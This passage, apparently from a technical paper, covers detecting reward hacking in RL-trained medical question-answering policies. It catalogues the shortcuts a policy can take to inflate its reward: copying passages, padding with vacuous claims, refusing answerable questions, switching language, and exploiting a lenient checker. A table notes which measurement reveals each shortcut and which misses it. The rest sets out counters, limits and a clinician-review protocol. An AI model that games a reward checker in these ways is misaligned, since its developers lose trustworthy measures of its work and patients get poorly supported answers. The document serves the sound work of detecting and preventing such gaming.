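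All these rates come from fixed sets of answers, so they don't show how well a judge would agree with clinicians after a policy had trained against it. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing how training affects agreement, but they report one rate for both policies together. Separate rates would show whether GPT-5.5 was less reliable on one policy's claims.

### Counting what the policy does

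Many shortcuts change something that a program can count without deciding whether any claim has support. Six counters cover most of them:

- words and claims per answer;
- searches per question;
- copy share;
- vacuous share;
- refusals, counted separately for questions that the passages can and can't answer;
- the share of answers in a different language from the question.

Developers can use a change in a counter to decide which answers to read. The change isn't necessarily bad, since a shorter answer may just contain less repetition. Of the counters, only the vacuous share depends on the training checker, so developers should compute it with a different one.

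Developers need limits to turn counters into a test. Pham and colleagues set a useful example by letting copying, vacuous sentences and refusals each rise by up to three points and requiring answers to keep at least 85% of their length. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, this means a copy share of at most 41.8%, a refusal rate of at most 9.1% and an average length of at least 62.5 words. The policy trained with a KL penalty meets the copying limit with a share of 39.2%, but misses the refusal limit at 14.7% and the length limit at 60 words.

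Developers should set the limits before they see the trained policy's answers, so that they can't choose limits the policy happens to pass. Pham and colleagues took a similar precaution with their instructions for judging whole answers. They tested the instructions on the base model and settled them before any judge saw a trained policy's answer.

A policy can also stay just inside a limit, for example by copying slightly less than half of each sentence, although Authored-Sentence Credit did not lead to this. Pham and colleagues' length limit applies only to short answers, so it would not catch padding with specific but irrelevant facts. Medical developers may want an upper limit too.

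Chen and colleagues used counters of this kind to check MedAgent-R1 for three shortcuts. One is to choose an answer first and then search for it, which would make the query more similar to the answer. The others are vague claims and close paraphrases of the evidence. A dash marks a figure the paper doesn't give.

| Measurement | Imitation only | Reward for correct answers only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
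| Similarity between query and answer | 0.38 | – | 0.41 |
| Specific medical terms per sentence | – | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| ROUGE-L with the best-supporting evidence | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

None of the changes is large, which is some evidence against these shortcuts. But the paper states no limits for these changes in advance, and it compares vagueness only with that of the policy trained on correct answers alone, not with that of the starting policy. Averages can also hide a minority of copied sentences. If 10% of the sentences had a ROUGE-L of 1 and the rest averaged 0.27, the overall average would still be 0.34. Manual inspection of 50 answers partly addresses this, because 78% of them combined information from several passages.

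### Which measurement reveals which shortcut

No single measurement reveals every shortcut, and several scores improve when a policy takes one.

| Shortcut | Reveals it | Can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the reference's words but not its meaning | a judge or clinician who compares the meaning | token F1, ROUGE |
| Improving only the format | correctness and support scored on the full text, with or without markers | total reward |
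| Leaving out hard claims | claims per answer, coverage of an expert's list of facts | support rate from any evaluator |
| Padding with easy claims | vacuous share, a clinician's rating of relevance | number of supported claims |
| Refusing answerable questions | refusals when the passages contain the answer | error rate of the remaining claims |
| Copying from the passages | copy share | support rate from any evaluator |
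| Answering from memory without a supporting citation | fabrication rate from an independent judge | accuracy |
| Answering from memory and finding a citation that fits | replacing the evidence and asking again | fabrication rate |
| Stopping the search | searches per question | support rate over searched questions only |
| Writing claims that the checker wrongly accepts | clinicians, or a judge that makes different errors | the training checker |
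| Switching to another language | a language detector | support rate from a checker that is lenient in that language |

### A proposed protocol for one training run

Nobody has tested the proposed protocol below as a whole. It assumes a medical question-answering policy trained for 500 steps on about 1,500 questions, and its limits would need adjusting for other systems.

Before training, the developers set aside three groups of questions that the policy never trains on:

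- 1,000 monitoring questions, which need no reference answers;
- 150 questions with two sets of passages each, one that contains the answer and one that doesn't;
- 250 final questions, which they don't use until training ends.

The evaluation also keeps the claim extraction method, the evidence limit, the judge and its instructions fixed throughout the run. *MedScore* (2025) reports that factuality scores vary with how answers are split into claims, which texts are used to check them and which model judges them, so changing any of these during the run could look like a change in the policy. The judge should come from a different model family than the training checker. To test the judge, two clinicians label 200 claims from the starting policy's answers. If the judge agrees with them on 88% of the claims, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points.

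Every 50 steps, the policy answers the monitoring questions. The developers record each part of the reward separately, along with the scores below. They pause training if the policy crosses the same limit at two checks in a row.

| Score | Limit, compared with the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Support rate from the training checker, minus the judge's | up by more than 5 points |
| Copy share, vacuous share, refusals | any of them up by more than 3 points |
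| Words per answer, claims per answer | either below 85% or above 130% |
| Searches per question | below 85% |
| Answers in the wrong language | more than 1% of answers |

Suppose the training checker's support rate rises from 70% to 90% while the judge's rises from 68% to 71%. The gap grows from 2 points to 19, so training stops if the next check confirms the increase. If refusals exceed their limit, the developers use the 150 paired questions to see whether the policy also refuses when the answer is in the passages. If it does, they don't resume training with the same reward.

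Monitoring requires many questions to detect a rise as small as three points. A rise in refusals from 5% to 8% means 30 more refusals in 1,000 answers, with a standard error of about 11. In 200 answers it means only six more, with a standard error of about five, which chance could easily explain. Ji and colleagues put the cost of using GPT-4.1 as the judge at $0.02 per claim, so checking 1,000 answers with four claims each would cost only $80.

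Clinicians can't read that many answers, so their sample depends on the smallest change worth detecting. To compare unsupported shares p₁ before training and p₂ after, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

claims. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 15% to 25%, the calculation is

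n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01 = 247

so 250 claims from each policy are enough. Detecting a rise from 15% to 20% would take about 900.

After training, both policies answer the 250 final questions, and a program marks one random claim in each answer. It marks only one because several errors in an answer can come from the same misread passage, so they wouldn't be independent evidence. Two clinicians read all 500 answers in random order, without knowing which policy wrote them. They decide whether the passages support the marked claim and whether the answer leaves out something the patient needs. A third clinician settles disagreements.

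Together with the 200 claims labelled before training, this makes 1,400 readings, or about 47 hours at two minutes each. If the clinicians disagree on 15% of the cases, the third clinician will need another 3.5 hours.

The developers should reject the trained policy if clinicians find significantly more unsupported claims or omissions. They should claim better support only if the 95% interval for the change in the rate of unsupported claims lies entirely below zero and the policy stays within all the limits on behaviour. Suppose clinicians reject 38 of the starting policy's 250 claims and 40 of the trained policy's 250. The rejection rate rises by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −5.6 to +7.2. If the training checker showed a gain of 20 points, most of that gain probably does not reflect better support.

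The same readings can reveal errors that the training checker and the judge share. Suppose both accept 200 of the trained policy's 250 claims. If clinicians reject none of the 200, the true rate of false acceptances among claims that both accept is probably below 3/200, or 1.5%. If they reject 20, the rate is about 10%, and the developers need a different judge before they train again.
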